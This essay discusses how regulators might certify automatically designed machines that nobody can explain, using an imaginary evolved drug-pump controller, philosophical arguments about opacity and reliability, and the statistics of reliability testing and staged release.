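A long service record is harder to supply. By 1860 passengers and crews were travelling about 2.8 billion miles a year on the western rivers, in steamboats whose engines had kept the same basic design for two decades. A new automated design has no service record, and rerunning the software produces another design without one. Regulators cannot create that experience, but they can stop a company from discarding it by requiring the company to keep one design in use.

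A machine's years in service are useful evidence of its safety only if someone records how much it was used and how often it failed. In 1949 the historian Louis Hunter complained that nobody knew the mileage or passenger numbers needed to calculate how dangerous steamboats had been. Other historians estimated them later, more than a century after the first federal act. Congress had been regulating steamboats without knowing whether travel was becoming safer. Requiring manufacturers to record units, hours, conditions and failures from the first day would cost little, and it would give certifiers of unexplained machines the data that steamboat inspectors lacked.

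None of this helps much when a failure is slow or hard to recognise. Everyone on the waterfront could tell when a boiler failed, and an anaesthetist can see when a patient stops breathing. Thalidomide injured children early in pregnancy, at about the time their mothers took it, but the injuries were usually discovered only at birth, months later. Doctors made the connection partly because the injuries were so unusual. If the drug had caused a small increase in some common defect, it might have stayed on sale for many more years. An antenna's failure is obvious when the signal drops, but a crack in a bracket can grow slowly without anyone noticing. A regulator can order inspections, but the inspector has to know where to look, and for an ordinary bracket he would have learned that from the designer.

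## Deciding whether to demand an explanation

Aspirin's success doesn't show that certifiers can do without explanations. A certifier who is offered an unexplained machine could approve it on its record, refuse it until somebody explains it, or ask why the manufacturer chose to build something nobody can explain. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended all three responses, but often with different machines in mind, so it helps to apply their arguments to the same one.

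Suppose a hospital wants to buy an automatic controller for the pumps in its intensive care unit. The pumps deliver noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The controller reads a patient's pressure every second and sets the speed of the pump. An evolutionary search arranged its few hundred logic gates, and the objective was the share of time that simulated patients spent in a target range of pressure. In a trial, the controller kept real patients in that range 94 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when nurses adjusted the pump by hand. Nobody can say how the gates do it. The controller also has a hidden dependency. It works well only if the drug takes about half a minute to travel down the tube and act, as it did with the tubing in the trial. (The controller and its figures are imaginary.)

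### Early warnings

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that automatic programming leaves designers without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He pointed to checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who wrote them.

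Wiener thought people might eventually come to understand every machine, but he worried about the delay. People can prevent a disaster only if they notice that something is going wrong and act before the machine has finished. A fast machine may finish before they can act, so being able to understand it later does not protect them.

Wiener compared the danger to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he can't sense his body's position. The hospital's nurses can switch off the pump at any time, but they have to know when to do it. They need to see whether the patient's pressure is falling or the dose is climbing, and a bedside monitor can show both. An explanation of the gates would be much less useful to them at that moment. Wiener's argument is therefore a good reason to demand timely information about what a machine is doing, but a weaker reason to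 demand an account of how it works.

He also urged people to make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The pump's objective counts only blood pressure, but too much noradrenaline can cut off the blood supply to the fingers and the gut. A controller could score very well by giving too much of it.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the reply, in which he insists that "a machine is not a genie" and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

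Both men could be right, because Samuel was writing about will and Wiener about foresight. Somebody wrote the instructions that produced the pump controller, but nobody intended it to depend on a particular tube. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) was still not persuaded. In comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good, and he objected to people blaming computers for human failings. The general benefits of computers are poor evidence about one pump, but his objection about blame is harder to dismiss.

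Hannah Arendt raised a political worry in the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958), soon after the first satellite went into orbit. Scientists could express their discoveries in mathematics and prove them by building things, she wrote, but perhaps could no longer explain them in ordinary speech. If people can do things they cannot think or talk about, she argued, they cannot judge whether to do them and end up at the mercy of any gadget that is technically possible.

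Hospital staff can discuss the pump without knowing how it works. They know what it is for, how well it did in the trial and who would suffer if it failed. But Arendt's worry does apply to the choice of dose. A higher dose protects the patient from low blood pressure but endangers his fingers, and doctors disagree about the right balance. The controller strikes a balance that nobody chose. The staff could at least measure that balance by recording the doses, then argue about it as they did before.

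The Polish writer Stanisław Lem expected machines that nobody would understand, and he wasn't very worried about them. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), quoted in a Eurozine essay, he observes that no single person understands all the machinery of industrial society, though society as a whole does. He thought cybernetics could produce devices that not even society understood. A nurse who uses an ordinary pump doesn't know how it works, but she can ring the manufacturer and reach somebody who does, whereas nobody there understands the evolved controller.

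Lem pointed out that people use their brains without knowing how brains work, and he imagined engineers growing technology much as nature grows organisms. The comparison gives the pump controller too much credit, because its earlier versions were selected only for how they performed in a simulator.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought incomprehensible programs already existed by 1976. Teams wrote them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anybody used them. According to the passages in Eurozine, Weizenbaum expected that nobody would know the criteria behind the computer's decisions, and that nobody would dare make substantial changes to the program because they would probably break it.

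The hospital would face both problems. A doctor who asks why the controller doubled a patient's dose will get no answer. If doctors want a gentler response for patients with head injuries, nobody will know which gates to change. Weizenbaum blamed lost history for problems like these, but the pump's manufacturer has a complete log of the search and still has both problems.

### Whether reliability is enough

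Philosophers of science took up the problem when researchers began to depend on simulations too long for anyone to check. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from two definitions by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

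Durán and Formanek take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification. A process is opaque to anyone who cannot access and check every step. A program that prints "hello world" isn't opaque to someone who knows how the processor works. Most scientific simulations are essentially opaque to everyone, because people have limited time and mental capacity.

By this definition, the pump controller may not be opaque. In a week, an engineer could follow one pressure reading through a few hundred gates and confirm that each gate did what it should. The engineer would then know every step but not the operating principle, which is why the resulting dose keeps the patient's pressure steady. A philosopher's account of how to live with epistemic opacity may therefore not cover a machine whose operating principle is unknown.

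In 2004 Humphreys concluded that people must stop insisting on transparency in computational science. The lecture slides *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* reproduce the passage, in which he leaves open what should replace it. Durán and Formanek's replacement is computational reliabilism. Slightly simplified, their argument is this:

1. A person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true results rather than false ones.
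2. A simulation can be reliable even if no human can check all its steps.
3. People can have good evidence that a simulation is reliable without checking all its steps.
4. They can therefore be justified in believing its results.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. In Goldman's theory, nobody has to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge reliability. Those methods may need support from other methods, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

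They describe four sources of evidence, which support the pump controller unevenly. The first is verification and validation. To verify a simulation, researchers check that the program correctly solves the equations they started with. The controller has no such equations, so the manufacturer can verify only that the chip matches the design file. The evidence from validation is stronger because the controller has been tested in a trial with patients.

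Robustness analysis, the second source, means looking for results that survive large changes in the model. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other dividing the population into regional groups. Their predicted timings for the epidemic's peak agreed closely, although one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population affected. The agreement suggests that the timing was not an accident of either model. The pump's manufacturer could similarly run the controller on patient simulators written by other teams. If the controller worked only on the simulator used in the search, it would probably be exploiting a quirk of that program.

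The third source is a history of successes and failures with similar methods, but evolved pump controllers have almost no such history. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own. Nobody is an expert on this arrangement of gates, although the hospital has experts on noradrenaline. Even under a theory meant to justify opaque processes, the controller has less support than an ordinary simulation.

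*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. Durán's example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to pick out criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán misreads as meaning that it classified about 95 per cent of the faces correctly. When the scientists assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still argues that its output does not justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, not on the curve of a mouth.

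Durán looks for evidence of technical performance, connection with established science, and scrutiny by a wider community. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses of radiation, shows why this is better than waiting for a track record. Its makers had not tested the software adequately, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a catastrophe when the software failed. A certifier could have discovered these faults before anyone was hurt. Durán also stresses that a system may be reliable only in some settings. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' judgement.

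In 2019, Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known version of the argument from medicine. Like Scherer, he holds that careful testing can justify a treatment that nobody can fully explain. Medical theories have often been wrong, so a good trial is better evidence than a plausible mechanism. It would therefore be inconsistent to reject a machine for being unexplained when it has passed a comparable trial. London adds that people should use such a machine only for the tasks it has been tested on.

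The pump suits this argument better than most machines, because doctors can run trials on it and nurses can watch it. But a trial supports conclusions only about the things that varied in it. The pump's trial included patients of many ages and illnesses, so its results are good evidence of how the pump will work on the next patient. Because all of them had the same tubing, nobody can tell from the trial whether the pump will work with the tubing in the hospital's next delivery.

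Some defenders of reliabilism also claim less for it than a manufacturer might hope. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, hold that reliability can justify doctors in trusting an algorithm's results, but cannot by itself justify acting on them. Doctors still have to settle who is responsible and what the patient wants. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that reliability also gives people a reason to use an output when they deliberate and act, though further evidence can defeat that reason. It proposes complementarity as a new sign of reliability, meaning that people and an AI system perform better together than either does alone. The hospital could test for this by letting the controller suggest doses for a nurse to accept or reject. The result would not apply to a controller that adjusts the dose by itself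 every second, because the nurse would have no time to contribute.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) presents a harder problem. When a doctor and a machine disagree, the seemingly sensible rule of deferring to the more reliable one can give conflicting answers, because reliability can vary with the group of patients used to measure it. Suppose the pump controller does better than nurses overall, worse for patients with irregular heartbeats, and better for patients over eighty. A man of 85 with an irregular heartbeat belongs to all three groups, and computational reliabilism gives the hospital no way to choose which group's figures to use. An explanation might settle the choice if it showed that the controller times its doses by the heartbeat and that age makes no difference.

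Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, argues that philosophers still have no adequate account of how opaque AI fits into the networks of trust that science depends on. A scientist who can't check a colleague's result can usually trust the colleague to understand it and answer for it. Certifiers depend on manufacturers in a similar way, but the pump's manufacturer can't answer for the design, only for the trial.

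### Whether only an explanation will do

The strongest argument for demanding an explanation starts from the fact that a certificate covers conditions nobody has tested:

1. Nobody can test every condition in the operating domain.
2. Test results alone do not show which differences between the tested and untested conditions matter.
3. Only knowledge of the mechanism shows this.
4. Without that knowledge, nobody is entitled to claim that the machine will work in untested conditions.

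To see what knowledge of the mechanism provides, compare the evolved controller with one that an engineer could write on a single line. This controller raises the dose when pressure is too low and reduces it when pressure is too high, at a rate proportional to the gap:

du/dt = K·(p* − p)

Here u is the dose rate, p the measured pressure, p* the target, and K a constant that the engineer chooses. Suppose that each unit of extra dose raises the pressure by G units after a delay of L seconds. By a standard result in control theory, the pressure settles at the target only if

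G·K·L < π/2.

Beyond that limit, the controller keeps reacting to outdated information and the pressure swings more and more widely. If G·K is 0.02 per second, the controller can tolerate delays up to about 79 seconds. For a patient who is twice as sensitive to the drug, the limit is about 39 seconds. With the original tubing and a delay of 30 seconds, both patients are safe. Wider tubing holds more fluid, and if it lengthens the delay to 45 seconds, only the first patient is safe. A hospital that tried the new tubing on a few ordinary patients would notice nothing wrong, but an engineer could find the danger with a hand calculation. Real patients are more complicated than this calculation assumes, but engineers can refine it.

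Nobody can derive such a limit for the evolved controller, but the third premise is still too strong. Feedback theory applies to any controller, so a competent engineer would think to vary the delay in a simulation even without understanding the gates. The manufacturer could also sample conditions at random. If the trial had drawn its tubing at random from everything that hospitals use, the average result would have covered differences in tubing without anyone needing to know the mechanism, although an average can hide a few dangerous combinations. Explanations can also mislead, as the boiler theorists showed.

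A weaker premise, that something must justify extending test results to untested conditions, is much easier to defend. If that justification isn't a mechanism, the manufacturer should say what it is. An operating principle is hardest to replace when showing that the list of conditions to check is complete, because general theory can only suggest conditions to include.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation added to a black box afterwards can't be completely faithful, she reasons, because a completely faithful one could replace the black box. Eurozine describes a program that identifies birds in photographs and gives reasons, such as a yellow body and a black cheek patch. One system identifies the bird, and a second system,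 given the name, composes a suitable description, so the reasons that seem to explain the identification played no part in it.

Rudin's other main premise is that, for many important problems, an interpretable model can perform as well as a black box. Her evidence comes largely from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as medical and criminal records, so it may not extend to machines. The premise seems likely to hold for pumps, because engineers have about a century of experience with readable feedback controllers. If a readable controller matches the evolved one by keeping patients in the target range 94 per cent of the time, the hospital has no good reason to buy the evolved one. If the readable controller manages only 90 per cent, the hospital can't decide on Rudin's argument alone, and has to weigh the extra time patients would spend in the target range against a risk that nobody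 can measure.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries less about any single unexplained machine than about how many there are. He calls an answer without an explanation "intellectual debt", by analogy with technical debt, the shortcuts that programmers take and have to fix later. One unexplained answer may be harmless, and medicine has often found the explanation later, as it did with aspirin. But as unexplained systems accumulate, they may interact. Suppose an evolved ventilator controller works beside the evolved pump. Changing the pressure in a patient's lungs changes his blood pressure, so each controller reacts to the other. Both may have done very well in separate trials, but certifiers who approve one machine at a time would never have examined the pair. The simplest precaution is to state in each certificate that no other unexplained controller may treat the same patient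 until somebody has tested them together.

### Inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that critics and defenders of black boxes both pay too much attention to the mechanism. People build a system for a purpose, and at some point they decide that it is fit for that purpose. They must have had reasons, good or bad, and others can demand to know them. In this sense no system is wholly inscrutable. Kroll calls it malpractice for owners to field a system without adequate reasons. He also objects to treating the harm systems do as an unforeseeable side effect, like some kinds of pollution, because this excuses failures in advance.

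Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system. An intensional understanding covers what its designers wanted it to do, how they designed it to do that, and why they chose that design over others. An extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. Either can expose a system that works for the wrong reason. His example is a lending model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may correlate strongly with creditworthiness, but they don't cause it, and an applicant could fool the model by dressing well. The pump controller's reliance on one kind of tubing is a similar fault.

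Kroll goes too far when he claims that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanism. He was writing about software, usually software that people had designed. The manufacturer can explain the arrangement of the pump's gates only by saying that it scored better than the others. Researchers who took the evolved audio-tone circuit apart could explain only some of it, and they were not hiding anything or being lazy.

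Samuel's argument about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim, and his complaint about blaming computers for human failings fits the pump case quite well. The manufacturer chose an evolutionary search over a readable controller, an objective that ignored the dose, and a trial with one kind of tubing. A certifier can question all of these choices without understanding a single gate, and a question about the tubing might have exposed the hidden dependency.

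### What an explanation is for

Kroll complains that people who call for explanations often fail to say who should learn what from them. This is partly why the philosophers above disagree. Wiener wanted to intervene in time, Weizenbaum wanted to know the criteria for decisions and be able to change them, and Zittrain is concerned with the health of science. This section distinguishes five purposes an explanation can serve.

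| Purpose | What would serve it for the pump | Whether the certificate needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting untested conditions | Knowing which changes in tubing, drug or patient would upset the controller | Yes, though not necessarily in the form of an operating principle |
| Repair and modification | Knowing which gates to change and what else would change with them | Only if the certificate permits repairs or modifications to the design |
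| Assigning blame | Records of readings, doses and alarms, and of who chose and tested the design | It needs the records but not an operating principle |
| Justifying a decision to those affected | A reason for this patient's dose that a doctor or relative can assess | Only if giving reasons is part of the requirement |
| Scientific knowledge | A general account that other researchers can test and use | No |

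Repair is the easiest to do without. If a controller fails, the hospital can replace it with an identical one, and the certificate can prohibit changes to the gates. This leaves Weizenbaum's problem unsolved, since doctors who want a gentler response for head injuries will need a new design and a new approval. That is expensive, but it doesn't make the approved controller less safe.

Investigators can often assign blame without knowing the operating principle. The controller is a fixed digital circuit, so they could feed the recorded pressures into an identical unit and see whether it ordered the same doses. If it did, the original unit wasn't faulty, and they would look next at the design, the tubing and the people who approved the combination. They could do none of this without the recording, so a certifier should require one.

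Justifying decisions is more important for some machines than for others. Nobody expects a nurse to explain why she turned a dial by two units and not three, and a patient can fairly accept the pump if doctors tell him how well it works and that nobody knows how. But a person who is refused a loan may want to challenge the bank's criteria themselves. Kroll notes that American credit laws give people a right to notice of adverse decisions so that they can have errors corrected. A machine that makes such decisions may have to give reasons to meet its requirement, however accurate it is.

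Scientific knowledge is valuable, so a regulator might reasonably ask a manufacturer to give researchers access to a design once it is on sale. But patients who already need the pump gain little by waiting for a theory of how it works, unless the theory would also reveal a danger.

The remaining purpose, prediction, is the only one that every certificate shares, because every certificate covers untested conditions. An operating principle would be a good basis for prediction, but sampling, a proof or a run-time monitor might also work, if the manufacturer can show that one of them covers those conditions. If the manufacturer can't, the certifier can limit the operating domain to what the evidence supports. A certificate that limited the pump to the make of tubing used in the trial would have prevented the accident, even though nobody knew that the tubing mattered.

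## Testing the machine, and how much a test can show

Trying the pump controller with another kind of tube was enough to reveal that it depended on its tubing, and this required no understanding of its gates. Testing catches many faults this way, and it often supplies most of the evidence a certifier will ever see for an unexplained machine. But the manufacturer has to run more trials to rule out rarer failures, and for the strictest targets the number of trials is impractically large.

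### Planning the test

A test should start from a written requirement and operating domain. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) argues that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. For the drone antenna described earlier, the tester might define a trial as one flight and a failure as any loss of signal longer than a second. The tester should also fix the number of flights in advance, because someone who can stop whenever the results look good will usually overstate the antenna's reliability.

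The acceptance tests must be different from the tests the design system used to score designs. The system kept designs that did well on those tests, so a good result on them is to be expected.

A bad design is more likely to pass an acceptance test by luck when the manufacturer tests many designs. Suppose a manufacturer generates 20 designs, all bad, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. Human designers rarely have 20 finished designs to submit, but a design program may produce them in a week. The manufacturer should therefore declare how many designs it tested, and if it selected one from several, that design should have to pass a fresh test.

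The tester then draws the conditions for each trial at random from the operating domain, in roughly the proportions that users will meet. He can add deliberately harsh trials, such as two millimetres of ice at −40 °C, but should report them separately, because the statistics below apply only to the random ones. He should also vary things that the specification doesn't mention, such as the paint, the batch of alloy and the electronics nearby. Much of this would be a waste of money with an ordinary machine, but with an unexplained one it is the best chance of finding a hidden dependency before customers do.

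When a trial fails, the tester should record how it failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A log that records only "failure" does not distinguish the two. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

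After a failure, engineers like to fix the fault and restart the count of successful tests from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including failures, and assume that the fix changed nothing. An unexplained machine needs a harsher rule. Fixing it may produce a new type, so the old successes no longer count in its favour, but I would still count the old failure against it because the same program and objective produced both designs.

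Last, the tester states the claim with its confidence, type, requirement and operating domain. The number of failures then determines how strong that claim can be.

### What a clean run is worth

Let p be the probability that the machine fails in one trial. If p is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, the probability that n trials all succeed is

(1 − p)^n.

Even a poor machine may have a clean run by luck. To allow for this, the tester finds the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. He sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

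p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a machine completes n tests without a failure, and n is large, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Tan's sample sizes for the statistical gate follow from it.

For 1,000 clean flights, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 0.299 per cent, or about one failure in 334 flights. A machine that fails on average once in 500 flights would have a 13.5 per cent chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure. One failure among the 1,000 raises the bound to about 0.47 per cent.

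The 95 per cent means that a machine with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than one chance in 20 of a clean run. It does not mean that 95 per cent of the machines that pass are good. With automated design, the share can be much lower. Suppose a program produces 100 designs, of which one never fails and 99 each fail in 0.3 per cent of flights. About five of the bad designs will have 1,000 clean flights, along with the good one. A certifier who approves a design because it passed will be wrong about five times in six.

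### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure to claim with 95 per cent confidence that its machine meets this limit. One machine running day and night would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours. A thousand copies would take about 340 years, provided the design stayed the same.

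Two papers from 1993 explain why no method of testing can get around this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that a single copy of software that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

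They then considered letting engineers fix faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 in 10^15. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing, so extrapolating saves almost no testing time.

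Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same job, each program fails once in a million executions, and the machine fails only when at least two of them fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10^−12

per execution. At one execution a second, that comes to about one failure per 100 million hours, calculated from three programs that somebody could actually test. But everything depends on the independence. Without it, Butler and Finelli put the probability of failure in an hour anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested 27 programs written to the same specification on a million inputs, and far more of them failed together than independence would allow.

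Engineers also cannot establish that the programs fail independently by watching for joint failures. Suppose each program fails once per 100,000 hours and both fail together once per 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. If engineers then concluded that the programs were independent, they would overestimate the machine's reliability several hundredfold. The same objection applies to running two different unexplained designs side by side and multiplying their failure rates.

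Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a machine that needs to act only once a day but that engineers can test ten times a second, which could meet their target in about 16 months of testing. An emergency shutdown system might come close to this, but a flight control computer wouldn't, because it takes ten or more inputs every second in ordinary use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about a machine, who watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

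t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the machine has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. Testers would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before it had an even chance of lasting a billion more.

They also give figures from the debugging of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the system's estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total time on test rose nearly twelvefold. Engineers find and remove the common faults early. The remaining faults are rare, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

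A manufacturer might point instead to the record of its design software. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product will meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2), if all n earlier products met theirs and the observer again started with no opinion. Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent, far below the confidence an airliner needs. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software, and there is none for pixelated metal either.

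Testing is still useful despite these results. A few thousand trials can support a claim of one failure in a thousand, which may be enough for a hobby drone. To claim higher reliability, the manufacturer needs another source of confidence, and the certifier needs a way to combine it with the tests.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayes' theorem is the standard way to combine prior judgments with test results. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and the theorem updates these probabilities using the results. But nobody has good reasons for a complete set of prior probabilities. Assessors tend to represent them with a mathematically convenient curve, and the answer may depend on details of the curve that they never meant to assert.

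In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs he can defend, and the method derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses a version that needs only P, the probability that the machine has no dangerous design fault. Suppose the machine has run for some time without an accident, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it will run for k times as long again without one.

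If the machine does have a fault, let x be the probability that it would have got through the past period anyway. The chance of a clean future is then

R = [P + (1 − P)·x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)·x].

The assessor doesn't know x, so he uses whichever value makes R smallest. The worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency, because a very frequent fault would already have caused an accident and a very rare one probably won't cause one soon. With P at 0.9 and k at 5, the worst x is about 0.69 and R is 94 per cent. An assessor who was 90 per cent sure of the design can therefore be 94 per cent sure that the machine will get through the next period, whatever the fault might be, even though that period is five times as long as the past one.

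Most of the confidence was there at the start. A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing needed. Bishop and colleagues report that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the car's death rate was a hundred times lower than one per 100 million miles would need 69 million. That is still a lot of driving, and it would be bold to be that sure about a new car.

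A prior can also lower confidence, which manufacturers like less. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), the same researchers start from the fact that careful safety cases sometimes turn out to be wrong. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a machine fails at most once in a billion uses, and thinks that if this is wrong, it fails at most once in a thousand. The risk on the next use is then at most

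0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−5.

This is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt, so making the claim stricter would barely change it. The manufacturer would do better to reduce the doubt or to limit the damage if the claim proves false.

Experience reduces the doubt, but slowly. In another of their examples, an assessor is 80 per cent confident in a limit of one accident in 100,000 uses. He needs 1,000 uses without an accident before he can put the risk of one on the next use at about one in 10,000.

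P is hard to justify for an unexplained machine. Engineers usually get this confidence from reviewing the design, but here they can review it only superficially. The machine's physics may provide some confidence, since a passive antenna has fewer ways to go wrong than a computer. Success in simulators that the search never used may add a little more. An assessor who can't explain why he chose 90 per cent should use a lower number.

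### Letting a fleet earn wider use

A regulator can also use Bishop and colleagues' 2022 method to decide how fast a staged release should go. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation over which accidents remain sufficiently unlikely. At any moment, it equals k times the amount of accident-free operation so far.

Suppose the regulator of the drones with the unexplained antenna is 92 per cent sure that the antenna has no fault that could bring a drone down, and wants a 95 per cent chance that each later stage passes without such an accident. For these figures, k is 5. If ten drones fly for six months without an accident, the total is 60 drone-months and the horizon is 300, so the regulator can let 50 drones fly for the next six months. If they have no accident either, the total is 360 drone-months and the horizon is 1,800, which is enough for 300 drones to fly for another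 six months.

If the regulator is only 50 per cent sure of the antenna at the start, k drops to 0.2. After the first 60 drone-months he could then allow only 12 more, so the same ten drones could fly for about five weeks before he had to look at the record again. Staged release still works, but more slowly than most investors would like.

A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than a fixed one. With k at 5 and a factory that delivers drones at a constant rate, the horizon in calendar time is about 1.45 times the period since production began, whatever that rate is. A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon. In an example with industrial vehicles, Bishop and colleagues follow a two-year pilot of five vehicles with production of ten a month, and the horizon drops to 10 months. If the factory instead makes three a month for the first year before moving up to ten, the horizon never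 drops below 15.4 months.

Staging can limit the damage from a fault, but it doesn't make the antenna safer. If the antenna has a fault, it will probably bring down a drone sooner or later, but there may be only ten drones in the air that month instead of 3,000, and the regulator can ground them. Once a fault appears, the regulator can no longer assume that there might be none, and has to redo the calculation on a different basis. The people underneath the first ten drones bear a risk that nobody has measured yet. The regulator can use the method to calculate how large a risk he is accepting on their behalf, given his own beliefs, but not to decide whether he may accept it.

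The calculation also assumes that the drones keep flying under the same conditions. Sixty drone-months of summer flying provide very little evidence about how they will perform in January. A regulator who widens the operating domain should not apply the whole horizon to the wider domain, and for an unexplained machine it is hard to say how much of it still applies.

### A radio in place of an oscillator

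Everything so far depends on trial conditions being a fair sample of the conditions of use. Automated design makes this less certain because the search will exploit anything that stayed constant while it ran, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a computer search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal of its own, as the quartz in a watch does. The program connected real transistors in different ways and scored the output, regardless of where the oscillation came from. One circuit produced a good oscillating signal that it had not generated itself. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, picking up radio waves from nearby computers, and the transistors amplified them.

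If a tester had run this circuit through a million trials on the same bench, it could have passed them all, and the rule of three would have put its failure rate below three in a million. That estimate would be correct for that bench, but in a field or a metal box the circuit would have had no signal to amplify. The tester would have learned more from one trial in another building than from all the others on the bench.

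A simulator can have the same kind of gap. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose searches found solutions nobody wanted. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately found controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These controllers braked so violently that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

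As with surrogate models, a search that keeps the top scorers also tends to keep designs that the simulator overrates. Feldt noticed the simulator's error because his results were suspiciously good. If the error had raised scores by 5 per cent instead of making them perfect, it would have looked like an improvement. This is a strong reason to do acceptance tests on real hardware.

### Copies that fail together

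The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, and tests on several copies of a machine are not fully independent because every copy has the same design. Such tests show whether the factory makes the machine consistently. But if the design fails in the cold, testing a thousand copies in a warm room will not reveal it.

Trials can fail to be independent without anybody noticing. Suppose a manufacturer makes 1,000 clean flights with the antenna, 100 a day for ten days, and claims a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. If the antenna's only weakness is a certain kind of weather, all 100 flights on a given day will succeed or fail together. The manufacturer has then made only ten independent trials, which give a bound of 26 per cent. The more failures depend on conditions that the flights share, the closer the true bound is to 26 per cent. Since nobody knows whether weather matters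 to this antenna, the tester should spread the flights over as many days, places and airframes as possible.

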